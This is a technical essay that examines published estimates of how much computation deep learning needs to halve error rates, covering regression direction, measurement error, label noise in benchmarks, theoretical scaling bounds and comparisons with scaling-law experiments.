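By this standard, the direction that Thompson and colleagues chose is defensible, since computation plausibly helps to cause low error and differences in method provide the other factors. *Pitfalls and Possibilities in the Analysis of Biomass Allocation Patterns in Plants* also warns against switching to the symmetric method by default, because simulations show that it is biased when the vertical variable is much noisier than the horizontal one, and that ordinary regression then does better. Whether 9 or a figure nearer 4 is more accurate for the 2020 data depends largely on how much of the scatter comes from mismeasured computation.

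### How mismeasured computation inflates the exponent

Random mistakes in computation move points sideways on the graph. The cloud of points becomes wider but no taller, so the best line through it is flatter. Kelly's *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data* (2007) reviews the effect, which shrinks both the slope and the correlation. If the mistakes are unrelated to everything else, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by

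$$\lambda = \frac{\text{variance of true log computation}}{\text{variance of recorded log computation}}.$$

This factor is below one whenever there are mistakes. The published exponent is therefore the true one divided by λ, and is too high.

The reverse regression is the extreme case. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, gives an example using the Tully-Fisher relation, which connects a galaxy's rotation speed to its mass. Fitting in one direction gives a slope of 3.68, and fitting in the other and inverting the result gives 4.04. If errors in the speeds were the only reason for the difference, the ratio of the two slopes, 0.91, would be λ. The corresponding ratio for ImageNet is R-squared, which is 0.43 in 2020 and 0.71 in 2022. An exponent of 3.9 would be right for 2020 if every model followed exactly the same curve and all the scatter came from errors in the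 recorded computation.

Nobody believes that, because methods do differ. It is possible to be more precise about what smaller mistakes would do. The published slopes, R-squared values and scatter imply that log computation has a standard deviation of about 0.8 in the 2020 data and nearly 1 in the 2022 data. Corrected exponents then follow from the formula for λ:

| Typical mistake in recorded computation | Corrected 2020 exponent | Corrected 2022 exponent |
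|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 8.6 | 11.7 |
| Factor of 2 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Factor of 3 | 5.8 | 9.2 |

In their 2022 appendix, Thompson and colleagues list several sources of error, including vague training times and confusion between multiply-adds and single operations, which changes a paper's operation count by a factor of two. If that error affected half the papers at random, the typical error (one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale) would be a factor of 1.4, and the 2020 exponent would fall only from 9.1 to 8.8. Errors would have to be several times larger to bring the exponent near 4.

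The 2022 data give a rough idea of the size of the errors. The line relating total operations to hardware burden, fitted to at most 11 ImageNet models, had an R-squared of 0.84. If the two measures were equally unreliable and their errors were unrelated, λ would be the square root of 0.84, about 0.92, and the 2022 exponent would fall from 12.1 to about 11.1. If all the disagreement came from the operation counts, λ would be 0.84 and the exponent about 10.2. Operation counts are generally the more reliable measure, so a modest correction seems more likely than a large one. However, this estimate uses very few models and would miss any error that affects both measures alike, such as an unreported round of pretraining.

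The operation counts that Thompson and colleagues filled in from network size for the 2020 version are a different case. If they fitted their line to estimate operations from size, each filled-in number is an average for networks of that size, and the true numbers lie on either side of it. This is called Berkson error, and it makes a slope less precise without flattening it much. If they fitted the line to estimate size from operations, then used it in reverse to estimate operations, the filled-in numbers would be too spread out, which flattens the slope. Their description, "regressing network size on gigaflops", suggests the second method, but people use that phrase loosely.

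Mistakes in the error rates are a much smaller worry. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 categories, so chance in the selection of images shifts a 20% error rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, far less than the scatter around either line. Most of the scatter must come from differences between methods or from mistakes in the computation figures. The thin evidence on the size of those mistakes favours methods as the larger cause, which supports the published direction of the regression. An exponent a little below the published one is a better guess than the reverse exponent, and the uncertainty for 2020 is wider than "7 to 13.9".

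### Description, prediction and cause

"Halving the error takes 500 times the computation" can mean at least three things, and the regression supports them to different degrees.

As a description of past papers, the 2020 line shows that models with about 500 times the operations per pass had, on average, half the error rate. For the same 51 models, the reverse regression, which predicts operations from error rate, shows that models with half the error rate had, on average, about 15 times the operations per pass, not 500. The difference is easy to miss, probably because the first finding sounds as if it should also hold in reverse.

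Which line to use for a prediction depends on what is being predicted. A team with a fixed budget can use the published line to estimate its error rate, with a wide margin for its own skill. Someone estimating the computation behind an existing model from its error rate should use the reverse line, provided that the model comes from the same period and mix of methods as the data. Predicting the computation needed for an error rate that nobody has reached is harder, because the data include no such models. It requires assuming that the curve keeps its shape and that methods keep improving alongside computation as they did before. Asked whether extrapolating so far is reasonable, Thompson and colleagues answer "Yes and no". They defend it as a way to convey the size of the problem but concede that the predictions aren't precise.

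The causal reading, which is the most demanding, is that using 500 times the computation with the same method would halve the error rate. Thompson and colleagues come close to this in 2022 when they write that every halving of the remaining error "requires" thousands of times as much computation. But the models with the most computation also tend to be the newest, and they benefit from better methods. A regression on computation alone attributes some of those improvements to computation. This makes the line too steep and the exponent too low as a measure of the effect of computation by itself, whereas mismeasurement has the opposite effect. Adding the year of publication to the 2022 regression does raise the exponent. Accuracy may also affect computation, if teams use more of it on methods that have already done well in small trials.

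More papers of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't separate these effects. That requires single-family experiments, which hold the method fixed. In July 2020, the writer Gwern complained on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, that such controlled experiments already existed and that the preprint had ignored them "in favor of grabbing random datapoints from the overall literature".

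## Repeating the estimate on four other tasks

The ImageNet exponent might be specific to ImageNet, so Thompson and colleagues repeated the fit for object detection, question answering, named-entity recognition and translation. They measured computation by hardware burden, which is the number of processors multiplied by their rated speed and the training time. The table includes the ImageNet fits that use the same measure.

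| Benchmark | Version | Score | Models | R-squared | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2020 | top-1 accuracy | 13 | 0.45 | about 14 | about 8 to 50 |
| ImageNet | 2022 | top-1 accuracy | 104 | 0.70 | 10.8 | 9.5 to 12.3 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2020 | F1 | 16 | 0.68 | 7.7 | about 5.5 to 13 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2022 | exact match | 12 | 0.87 | 10.5 | 8.3 to 14.3 |
| MS COCO | 2020 | average precision | 33 | 0.29 | about 50 | about 30 to 105 |
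| MS COCO | 2022 | average precision | 20 | 0.81 | 16.0 | 13.0 to 21.3 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 2020 | F1 | 13 | 0.42 | about 50 | about 33 to 270 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 2022 | F1 | 12 | 0.43 | 37.2 | 20 to 200 |
| WMT 2014, English to French | 2020 | BLEU | 13 | 0.52 | about 50 | about 25 to 120 |
| WMT 2014, English to French | 2022 | BLEU | no fit | – | none | – |

The 2022 intervals are the published ones. The 2020 version gives no intervals for these fits, but they can be calculated from its F statistics. In a regression with one explanatory variable, the F statistic is the square of the ratio of the slope to its standard error, so it retains some of the precision that the slopes lose in rounding.

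In every fit in the table, models with a larger hardware burden tended to have lower errors, and chance alone would rarely produce associations this strong. The exception in 2020 was English-to-German translation, which is not in the table and for which Thompson and colleagues found no significant slope because the models all used similar amounts of computing power. In 2022, they gave the same reason for publishing no slope for translation at all, though they still saw a correlation. They therefore dropped the exponent of about 50 for English-to-French translation.

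### Why exponents near 50 are fragile

In 2020, Thompson et al. reported a slope of 0.02 for each of MS COCO, CoNLL 2003 and English-to-French translation. Any slope from 0.015 to 0.025 rounds to 0.02, so the exponent could be anywhere from 40 to 67. Halving the error would take about a trillion times the computation at the lower end and more than 100 million times that at the upper end.

The paper's projections evidently come from unrounded slopes, so they can be used to recover the missing digits. On CoNLL 2003, the projected computation rises from 10¹³ gigaflops at an error of 6.5% to 10⁶¹ at 1%. The logarithm of computation rises by 48 while the logarithm of the error falls by 0.81, which gives an exponent of about 59. The same calculation gives 45 for MS COCO and 42 for translation. "Around 50" covers all three exponents, but halving the error takes 130,000 times as much computation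 with an exponent of 59 as with one of 42.

Sampling error adds more uncertainty than rounding. The 2022 interval for CoNLL 2003 includes slopes as small as 0.005, which is why it extends from 37.2 up to 200 but only down to 20. Thompson and colleagues describe the CoNLL result as preliminary.

The slopes are small partly because the models barely differ in error. The published statistics for the 33 MS COCO models of 2020 imply a standard deviation of about 0.02 in log error, so a typical model's error was within about 5% of the average (for example, 52.5% instead of 50%). Using such data to estimate what halving the error would require means extrapolating well beyond most of the observed differences. The 16 SQuAD models vary more, with a standard deviation of about 0.19, or a factor of 1.5. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 score on SQuAD rose from 67.75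 in August 2016 to 95.38 in 2020, which cut the gap to a perfect 100 almost sevenfold.

### Detection and translation scores as error rates

The fits treat the shortfall from a perfect score as an error that more computation could eventually remove. Suppose instead that some part of it, *f*, is out of reach, and that computation follows a power law with exponent *a* in the removable part, *E* − *f*. A line fitted near error *E* then gives

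$$\text{apparent exponent} = a\,\frac{E}{E-f}.$$

This makes little difference if *f* is small compared with *E*. But as *E* gets close to *f*, the apparent exponent becomes very large even though the true exponent has not changed.

Translation is the clearest case. BLEU measures how many short runs of words in a system's translation also appear in a human reference translation, with a penalty for translations that are too short. Only a translation identical to a reference scores 100, and Thompson and colleagues note that a human translator may fall short of that. *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks* (2023) measured human performance directly for English to German. It used 500 sentences from the WMT 2014 test set, each with ten human translations, and scored one randomly chosen translation of each sentence against another. The average BLEU was 42.5, so professional translators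 have an error rate of 57.5% by Thompson and colleagues' definition. The 42.5 may be slightly too high, because sampling with replacement can match a translation with itself.

The best English-to-German system in the 2022 collection scored 35.1, which is an error of 64.9%. If *f* is 57.5%, the formula multiplies the true exponent by almost nine, so an exponent of 5 would appear as about 44. The human score isn't a strict upper limit, since a system could beat it by always choosing the most common wording. Even so, an exponent near 50 could come from the scoring scale rather than from great difficulty in improving translations.

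The human translations came from *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018). In the same study, three professional translators compared a system's output with the reference without knowing which was which. For English to French, they preferred the system 46.4% of the time and the reference 42.0%, and the rest were ties. That system's BLEU score was 41.0, so its "error" was 59% even though it roughly matched the human reference. For English to German, where the system scored 24.8, they preferred the reference 80% of the time. BLEU does distinguish a weak system from a strong one, but subtracting the score from 100 doesn't give the share of the translation that is wrong.

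Average precision, the MS COCO score, has a milder version of the problem. It depends on how well a detector's boxes overlap the true ones, measured as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020) describes the score as the mean of the average precision for each class of object at overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, in steps of 0.05. A detector that found and named every object, reported nothing false, and drew every box with an overlap of 0.82 would pass seven of the ten thresholds and score 70. Its 30% error would come entirely from slightly misplaced box edges.

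More computation could in principle improve the boxes, so this error is not a fixed floor as it is for BLEU. But the weight that average precision gives to loose boxes, missed objects and wrong names has no particular connection to how much computation each takes to fix. An exponent for average precision therefore describes progress on the overall score and need not hold for any one of those faults.

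### Question answering and human scores

Between versions of the paper, Thompson and colleagues changed the SQuAD score in their regression from F1 to exact match. Unlike exact match, F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the expected answer is "October 1512", the answer "in October 1512" fails on exact match but does well on F1. Human annotators score 91.2 on F1 and 82.3 on exact match, so the same human answers have an error of either 8.8% or 17.7%. Because the exponents 7.7 and 10.5 are based on different scores, the rise is not evidence that progress came to require more computing power. Their intervals also overlap.

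Most of the human "errors" are probably not failures of comprehension. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), who introduced the benchmark in *SQuAD*, reported human scores of 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1 for the first release. They found that most disagreements between annotators were about whether to include inessential words. They also examined 192 questions and classed 6.1% as ambiguous, either because they disagreed with the given answer or because the question had no single answer.

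By 2022 the best systems had passed the human exact-match score by 8.3 points. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, argue that the human score is probably too low, because it comes from checking one annotator's answer against those of two others, while a system can match any of the three. Ambiguity doesn't set an exact floor on error, since a system can learn which wording annotators tend to choose. But some of the last few points on SQuAD come from imitating the annotators, and there is little reason to expect the power law from earlier progress to hold for those gains.

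### Wrong labels in CoNLL 2003

The F1 score for CoNLL 2003 combines precision, the share of the names a system reports that are right, with recall, the share of the real names that it finds. Only exact matches count, so a system that marks "World Cup" where the reference answer is "1993 World Cup" is counted as reporting a false name and missing a real one. Many of the reference answers are wrong, so the score isn't a reasonable measure of error, though it would be if they were right.

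For *CrossWeigh* (2019), five trained annotators rechecked the test set and corrected labels in 5.4% of its sentences. Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CleanCoNLL*, changed 9.4% of the labels in the test set. They also inspected 100 cases where a leading model disagreed with the original label, and judged the model right in 47 of them. That percentage is rough because the sample is small, and the two researchers who judged the cases had also corrected the labels.

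Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, reached a similar figure with a different method. They corrected 457 labels in the test set, left the training data unchanged, and rescored three leading models. The F1 score of LUKE, the best of the three, rose from 94.44 to 97.10, which removed nearly half of its apparent error. XLM-R FLERT's score rose from 93.64 to 95.98.

Correcting the labels also widens the gap between LUKE and XLM-R FLERT. LUKE's error is 13% lower than XLM-R FLERT's on the original labels and 28% lower on the corrected ones, which makes the gap 2.4 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. If a line were fitted to these two models alone, correcting the labels would divide its exponent by 2.4. By the formula above, the apparent exponent near LUKE is almost twice the true one, because bad labels account for about 2.7 points of LUKE's 5.6% error. Most of the older systems'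 errors are real, so the inflation is smaller for them, and bad labels probably explain only part of the high CoNLL exponent.

The teams that corrected the labels still disagree on some of them, partly because they follow different conventions. For example, the original rules treat "Japan" as a location even when it means the national football team, and some later versions change it to an organisation. A system that followed Rücker and Akbik's labels perfectly would differ from the original labels on far more than 2% of names, yet Thompson and colleagues projected the cost of reaching error rates of 2% and 1%. However much computation it used, a system could reach those rates only if it also learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

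### Why the MS COCO exponent fell

The fall from about 50 to 16 is the largest change between versions. At an exponent of 45, the unrounded 2020 figure, halving the error takes about 35 trillion times the computation; at 16 it takes about 65,000 times. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, because the intervals do not overlap. (The standard error printed for MS COCO in 2022, 0.012, is probably a misprint. The F statistic and the published interval both imply about 0.007.)

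One change was in the range of the data. The best detector in the 2020 collection had an average precision of 53.3, and the best in 2022 had 63.3. The published statistics imply that the standard deviation of log error roughly tripled between the two fits, from 0.02 to 0.07, while that of log computation less than doubled. Error therefore varied more for the same spread in computation, which makes the line steeper and the exponent smaller.

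The points also lie much closer to the line, with R-squared rising from 0.29 to 0.81. This may be partly because the 2022 definition counts pretraining. If pretraining is left out, a detector that starts from a heavily pretrained network can have the same hardware burden as one that does not, and the difference between their errors looks like noise. Counting it moves the heavily pretrained detector to the right, where its lower error fits the trend.

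The reverse regression, which estimates computation from error, gives an exponent of about 13 in both versions. This lends some support to the idea that the 2020 figures were simply noisier, because random mistakes in recorded computation flatten the ordinary regression line but not the reverse one. However, a wider range of error rates could produce the same pattern.

The two papers do not support a firmer conclusion, because at least 13 of the 33 models from 2020 are missing from the later fit, and seven of the 20 models in that fit have a hardware burden converted from operation counts. Refitting the original 33 models with pretraining included would separate the effect of changing the definition from the effect of changing the models, but neither paper includes such a fit.

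### Which exponents are usable

Among the four added tasks, SQuAD has the most dependable exponent. Its models cover a wide range of errors, and the exponent is between 5 and 15 in both versions, which is compatible with the ImageNet results. But with only 12 or 16 models, one unusual system could noticeably move the line. The MS COCO exponent of 16 can serve as a rough description of detectors up to 2022, but its narrow interval doesn't cover the doubts about measurement. For CoNLL 2003 and translation, the data show little more than that systems with more computing power tended to score better.

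Even on SQuAD, the shape of the curve is uncertain. Thompson and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve, in which equal rises in performance multiply computation by the same factor. Its R-squared on SQuAD was 0.76, against 0.68 for the power law. On MS COCO, CoNLL 2003 and English-to-French translation, the power law had the higher R-squared, but by no more than 0.03. These comparisons are rough, as on ImageNet, but they give no strong reason to prefer a power law on any of the four tasks.

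## Checking the exponent against statistical theory

Thompson and colleagues also concluded on theoretical grounds that computation must grow at least as the fourth power of performance, so halving the error takes at least 16 times the computation. Their measured exponents for ImageNet, 9 in 2020 and about 12 in 2022, are far above four, and they took the gap as a sign that deep learning could become much more efficient.

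### Deriving the fourth power

The argument starts from overparameterization, where a network has more parameters than training examples. Statisticians traditionally avoided this because such a model can memorize its examples, including their noise, and then do badly on new ones. Large neural networks often do well anyway, partly because the usual training methods steer them towards simpler solutions, an effect known as regularization. Thompson and colleagues give the example of Noisy Student, which has 480 million parameters for ImageNet's 1.2 million images.

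Let *N* be the number of parameters, *D* the number of training examples, and *R* the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predictions and correct values. In this argument, performance *P* is 1/*R*.

1. Every example passes through the whole network, so training costs roughly parameters times examples: $C \propto N D$.
2. To stay overparameterized, the network must grow in proportion to the data: $N \propto D$, and so $C \propto D^2$.
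3. The error falls at best as one over the square root of the data: $R \propto 1/\sqrt{D}$, and so $D \propto 1/R^2 = P^2$.
4. Substituting step 3 into step 2 gives $C \propto (P^2)^2 = P^4$.

Step 3 follows the same rule as opinion polls, where halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents. Four times the data then requires four times the parameters, and therefore 16 times the computation.

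The 2020 version writes the result as O(Performance⁴), which strictly means that computation grows *no faster* than the fourth power of performance. The 2022 version corrects this to Ω, the symbol for a lower bound. Thompson and colleagues call the derivation a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and in their 2020 research brief they wrote only that the bound "might be as low as" the fourth power. Step 2 also takes effect only after the training set has grown a lot. Noisy Student has 400 parameters for every image, so its training set could grow 400-fold before the network stopped being overparameterized.

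### The lasso simulation

To show what flexibility costs, Thompson and colleagues ran a simulation in linear regression, where the theory is better developed. They generated data from an equation with 1,000 possible inputs, only 10 of which affected the outcome, and added random noise. Then they compared four models:

- The oracle model uses exactly the 10 inputs that matter.
- The expert model uses nine of them and one that is irrelevant.
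- The flexible model uses all 1,000 and estimates them by ordinary least squares.
- The regularized model also uses all 1,000 but estimates them with the lasso, a method that penalises non-zero coefficients and so sets many of them to zero.

In results averaged over 1,000 runs, the flexible model needed 1,500 observations to do as well as the oracle did with 15. The lasso needed 175. The expert model beat the lasso when data were scarce, but it stopped improving because it lacked one of the relevant inputs, and the lasso overtook it.

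The hundredfold difference between 15 and 1,500 follows from a standard formula. With *d* parameters and *n* observations, the error of least squares is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so 100 times as many parameters need 100 times as much data. For the lasso the error is proportional to $\sqrt{s \log d / n}$, where *s* is the number of inputs that matter. Adding irrelevant inputs therefore raises the need for data only slowly. It still raises the cost of the calculation, as multiplying parameters by observations shows:

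| Model | Parameters | Observations needed | Parameters × observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| Flexible, least squares | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500,000 |
| Flexible, lasso | 1,000 | 175 | 175,000 |

By this rough measure, the lasso needs about 12 times as much data as the oracle but more than 1,000 times as much computation, because a modeller who doesn't know in advance which inputs matter has to include all of them.

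The simulation illustrates that flexibility requires more computation, but it doesn't test the fourth power because the number of parameters stays at 1,000. With *d* fixed, computation grows in proportion to *n* and the error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives a second power. If *d* grew in proportion to *n*, the least-squares error would not fall at all. Only the lasso formula would then give roughly a fourth power, and in this example there would be no reason to use more than 1,000 inputs. The analogy also leaves out a benefit of making a real network larger, which is that it can represent patterns a smaller one can't. Baldi, in *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization*, also uses mathematical examples to argue that linear regression's rules about parameter counts fail for deep networks.

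### Error rates behave like squared errors

The ImageNet error rate is not a root mean squared error. In a footnote to the 2020 version, Thompson and colleagues point out that one can relate classification error to *mean* squared error by writing each label as a list, with a 1 for the right category and a 0 for every other. A wrong prediction then has a 1 where there should be a 0 and a 0 where there should be a 1, so its squared error is 2. A right prediction has a squared error of 0. The average squared error is therefore twice the error rate, so the error rate is proportional to $R^2$, not *R*.

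If *R* falls as $1/\sqrt{D}$, the error rate falls as $1/D$. Step 3 becomes $D \propto P$, and the exponent drops from four to two, so halving the error rate would take only four times the computation.

Thompson and colleagues tried to generalize the bound in 2022, arguing that it covers any measure that converges as $1/\sqrt{n}$, including most of the losses that neural networks are trained to reduce. But some of these losses can converge faster. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues argue that the loss of a fixed-size network approaches its final value as $1/D$ once the amount of data, $D$, is much larger than the number of parameters, and their experiments with deep networks were consistent with this.

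That does not make the second power a realistic target. When Bahri and colleagues trained overparameterized networks, the loss fell more slowly, at rates that depended on the data. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) gives a general reason for linear models. It finds that the loss falls at the data-dependent rate as the scarcer resource, parameters or data, increases, and at the $1/D$ or $1/N$ rate as the other increases. Anyone trying to reach a low error with little compute will increase both, so the slower rates are the ones that matter.

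A fourth power does appear in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), which proves that a model's distance from its limiting error is at most $N^{-1/2} + D^{-1/2}$, plus a term that shrinks quickly with training. If *N* and *D* grow together, this gives $C \propto P^4$. But because the result is an upper bound on error, it shows only that this much computation is sufficient, and Thompson and colleagues need a proof that it is necessary.

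### Easy and hard classification problems

How fast a classifier can learn depends heavily on the problem. Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers*, note that without assumptions about the data, the error typically falls as $D^{-c/d}$, where *c* is a constant and *d* is now the number of dimensions of the input. For inputs with many dimensions, such as photographs, that can be extremely slow. The error falls faster if the categories are well separated, so that few items are ambiguous. Tepakbong and colleagues prove that when there are two categories with a clear gap between them, the error of deep networks can fall even faster than $1/D$, provided that the probability of each label varies smoothly enough with the input.

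If the error falls as $D^{-\alpha}$ and the network grows in proportion to the data, computation grows as performance to the power $2/\alpha$. This exponent is four when the error falls as $1/\sqrt{D}$, two when it falls as $1/D$, and less than two when it falls faster than $1/D$, so four is not a universal minimum.

Some real images do seem well separated. *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification* (2018) examines mixtures of cat and dog photographs near a network's boundary between the two. The mixtures looked unrealistic, which suggests that few real photographs fall there. Cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, though, whereas many of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are breeds of dog. The theorems also assume that training finds the best-fitting network, which ordinary training may not do. They show that the fourth power is not a general law, but not that better scaling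 is possible on ImageNet.

### Later explanations of scaling exponents

More recent theories treat network size and data as separate limits. Suppose that the loss due to limited size falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ and the loss due to limited data as $D^{-\beta}$. Let *P* now be one over the removable loss, the part that more parameters and data could eliminate. Reaching a given *P* takes $N \propto P^{1/\alpha}$ and $D \propto P^{1/\beta}$, and multiplying the two gives

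$$C \propto P^{\,1/\alpha + 1/\beta}.$$

The reasoning here doesn't require overparameterization, so it can apply to large language models, which usually train on many more tokens (words or pieces of words) than they have parameters. For example, each model in the Pythia family trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the largest has 12 billion parameters, or one for every 25 tokens.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derive both rates for language models from general mechanisms:

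- A language model's last step, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities for the next token. As the probabilities become more sharply peaked, the signal that drives training fades, and the loss falls as the cube root of training time. When every step uses new text, time is roughly proportional to data, so β is 1/3.
- A network of limited width packs in more features than it has dimensions. The features interfere with one another, and the resulting error is inversely proportional to width.
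- Successive layers average out one another's errors, so the error from limited depth is inversely proportional to depth.

The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth. If width and depth grow together, *N* grows as the cube of either, and α is also 1/3. Reaching a given loss with the least computation requires increasing tokens in proportion to parameters, so step 2 of the fourth-power argument still holds for language models, but for a different reason. Computation therefore grows as the sixth power of performance. Liu and Gore present all this as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

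Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, trace the data exponent to properties of the text. The correlation between two tokens *n* apart falls as $n^{-b}$. A model can learn from a correlation only if it exceeds the sampling noise, which falls as $1/\sqrt{D}$ with the amount of training data *D*, so the distance over which the model can use context grows as $D^{1/(2b)}$. If the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls as $n^{-g}$ with *n* tokens of context, the loss falls as $D^{-g/(2b)}$. The square root familiar from statistical theory therefore applies to the noise in the correlations, and the loss falls much more slowly.

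Cagnetta and colleagues measured *b* and *g* in two collections of text. They predicted data exponents of 0.185 for simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and the learning curves of small language models matched these predictions. In the formula above, the data alone would then contribute 5.4 or 7.1 to the computation exponent, which is more than four even if the network doesn't grow.

For models trained on molecules, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a size exponent of about 1 and a data exponent of about 0.54, which are very different from the results above.

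| Source | Size exponent (α) | Data exponent (β) | Implied exponent for computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Liu and Gore | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, simple stories | – | 0.185 | more than 5.4 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, Wikipedia | – | 0.141 | more than 7.1 |
| Chemistry models | about 1 | 0.54 | about 2.9 |

The last column is calculated from the formula, assuming that each rate holds as the other resource grows. If that assumption is right for the chemistry models, their exponent is already below the supposed minimum of four.

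Theorists disagree about how much these exponents depend on the data. Liu and Gore think the exponents are fixed for current language models, and suggest that data-dependent exponents like those of Cagnetta and colleagues describe an earlier stage of training. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found power laws even in artificial data with no power-law structure, but the exponents shifted steadily as the language became simpler. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, doubts that theory can explain the full range of measured exponents.

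For images, Bahri and colleagues come closest to a prediction by relating the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data really vary. In their simplest case, α and β are both 4 divided by that number, so the exponent for computation is half the number of dimensions. An exponent of 12 would correspond to 24 dimensions. But the relationship was much less clear for standard image datasets than for artificial ones, and it concerns the loss, not the error rate.

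### What the gap between four and nine can show

Thompson and colleagues wrote in both versions that computation was growing faster than the known lower bounds, "suggesting that substantial improvements might be possible". Apart from the doubts about four, comparing it with nine is a problem because the 2020 exponent is for operations per pass, which reflect only the size of the network. Steps 2 and 3 alone give $N \propto P^2$, so the theoretical counterpart of the measured 9 is about 2. The 2022 exponent is based on total operations and should be compared with 4.

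Even that comparison is loose, because the theory describes the effect of enlarging the training set. A team that trains only on ImageNet uses the same 1.2 million images whatever the size of its network. Much of the measured trend may reflect gains from larger networks on fixed data, which the $1/\sqrt{D}$ rule does not cover.

The theoretical exponents also apply only to removable error, whereas the regression uses total error. If mislabelled or ambiguous images made 6.7 percentage points of error impossible to remove, a true exponent of 6 would look like 9 around an error rate of 20%, and the difference would not be due to inefficient methods.

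A lower bound can be far below what any method can achieve, so the gap is weak evidence that a better exponent is available. Large savings are also possible without a better exponent. Liu and Gore expect near-term progress to come from the constants in front of the power laws, and cite Muon, a newer training algorithm that appears to speed up training by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same. The case for better exponents rests on examples such as one from Cagnetta and colleagues, in which convolutional networks learned artificial hierarchical data better than their theory predicts for transformers, the usual design for language models. They caution that the result may not carry over to natural language.

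## Comparing the estimate with experiments on single model families

On 16 July 2020, Gwern complained that the preprint ignored existing experiments on single model families. Gwern listed a dozen papers on scaling and found none of them in the preprint's references. A commenter later replied that several were in the study's comparison table, but apologised when Gwern pointed out that the table appears only in the 2022 version. Gwern gave the revision some credit for acknowledging the earlier research, but was not "impressed by their round 2 stuff".

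Gwern was right about the omission. It matters because the experiments often give exponents quite different from the paper's estimate, partly since the two methods measure different things and partly due to weaknesses in one or the other.

### Hestness and colleagues: growing the dataset

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of GPU time at Baidu Research to study translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each training set into random subsets of roughly doubling size and, for each subset, searched for the network that did best on separate test items. In all four areas, the error fell as a power of the amount of training data, with exponents ranging in magnitude from about 0.07 for predicting words to 0.31 for ImageNet.

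These are slopes for data, so they need converting before anyone can compare them with the study's exponent. On ImageNet, Hestness and colleagues trained ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, on between 1 and 800 images per category. The best network size *N* grew as the 0.573 power of the number of images *D*. If the number of epochs stays the same and operations per pass grow in proportion to parameters, then

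$$C \propto N D \propto D^{1.573}, \qquad E \propto D^{-0.309}, \qquad C \propto P^{1.573/0.309} \approx P^{5.1}.$$

Halving the error would then take about 34 times the computation, compared with about 4,400 times in the 2022 across-paper estimate. The exponent also depends on how error is measured. Top-5 error counts an image as wrong only if the right label is not among the network's five best guesses. For the same ResNets, it has a slope of 0.488 and therefore an exponent of only 3.2.

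Part of the difference from the across-paper estimate probably comes from the data. Hestness and colleagues enlarged the training set along with the network, but many teams that published ImageNet models did not. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes how error changes when only the network grows, with examples that include the small images of CIFAR-10. The error falls roughly as a power law, then levels off at a value that depends on the amount of data. Networks that reach this limit flatten the fitted line and raise the exponent.

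Hestness and colleagues also found that better designs and training methods lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of word-prediction network had nearly identical slopes. Changing the training algorithm for a character-prediction network reduced its loss by about 5% but changed the slope only from 0.094 to 0.095. If this held everywhere, better methods would reduce the computation needed by a constant factor without changing the exponent.

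### Kaplan and Hoffmann: language models

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) appeared in January 2020, six months before Thompson and colleagues' preprint. It reported on transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss was proportional to network size to the power −0.076 when data were plentiful, and to the amount of data to the power −0.095 when the network was large enough. With the best network size for each computing budget, the loss was proportional to computation to the power −0.050. In Thompson and colleagues' terms, the exponent is about 20, so halving the loss takes about a million times the computation.

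The exponents of 20 for language and 12 for ImageNet are on different scales, because the first measures how loss changes and the second how error rate changes. They therefore don't show that language is harder to learn than images. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 4 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.8% for the right token, and a loss of 2 to 13.5%. Halving the loss has no fixed relation to halving the number of wrong guesses.

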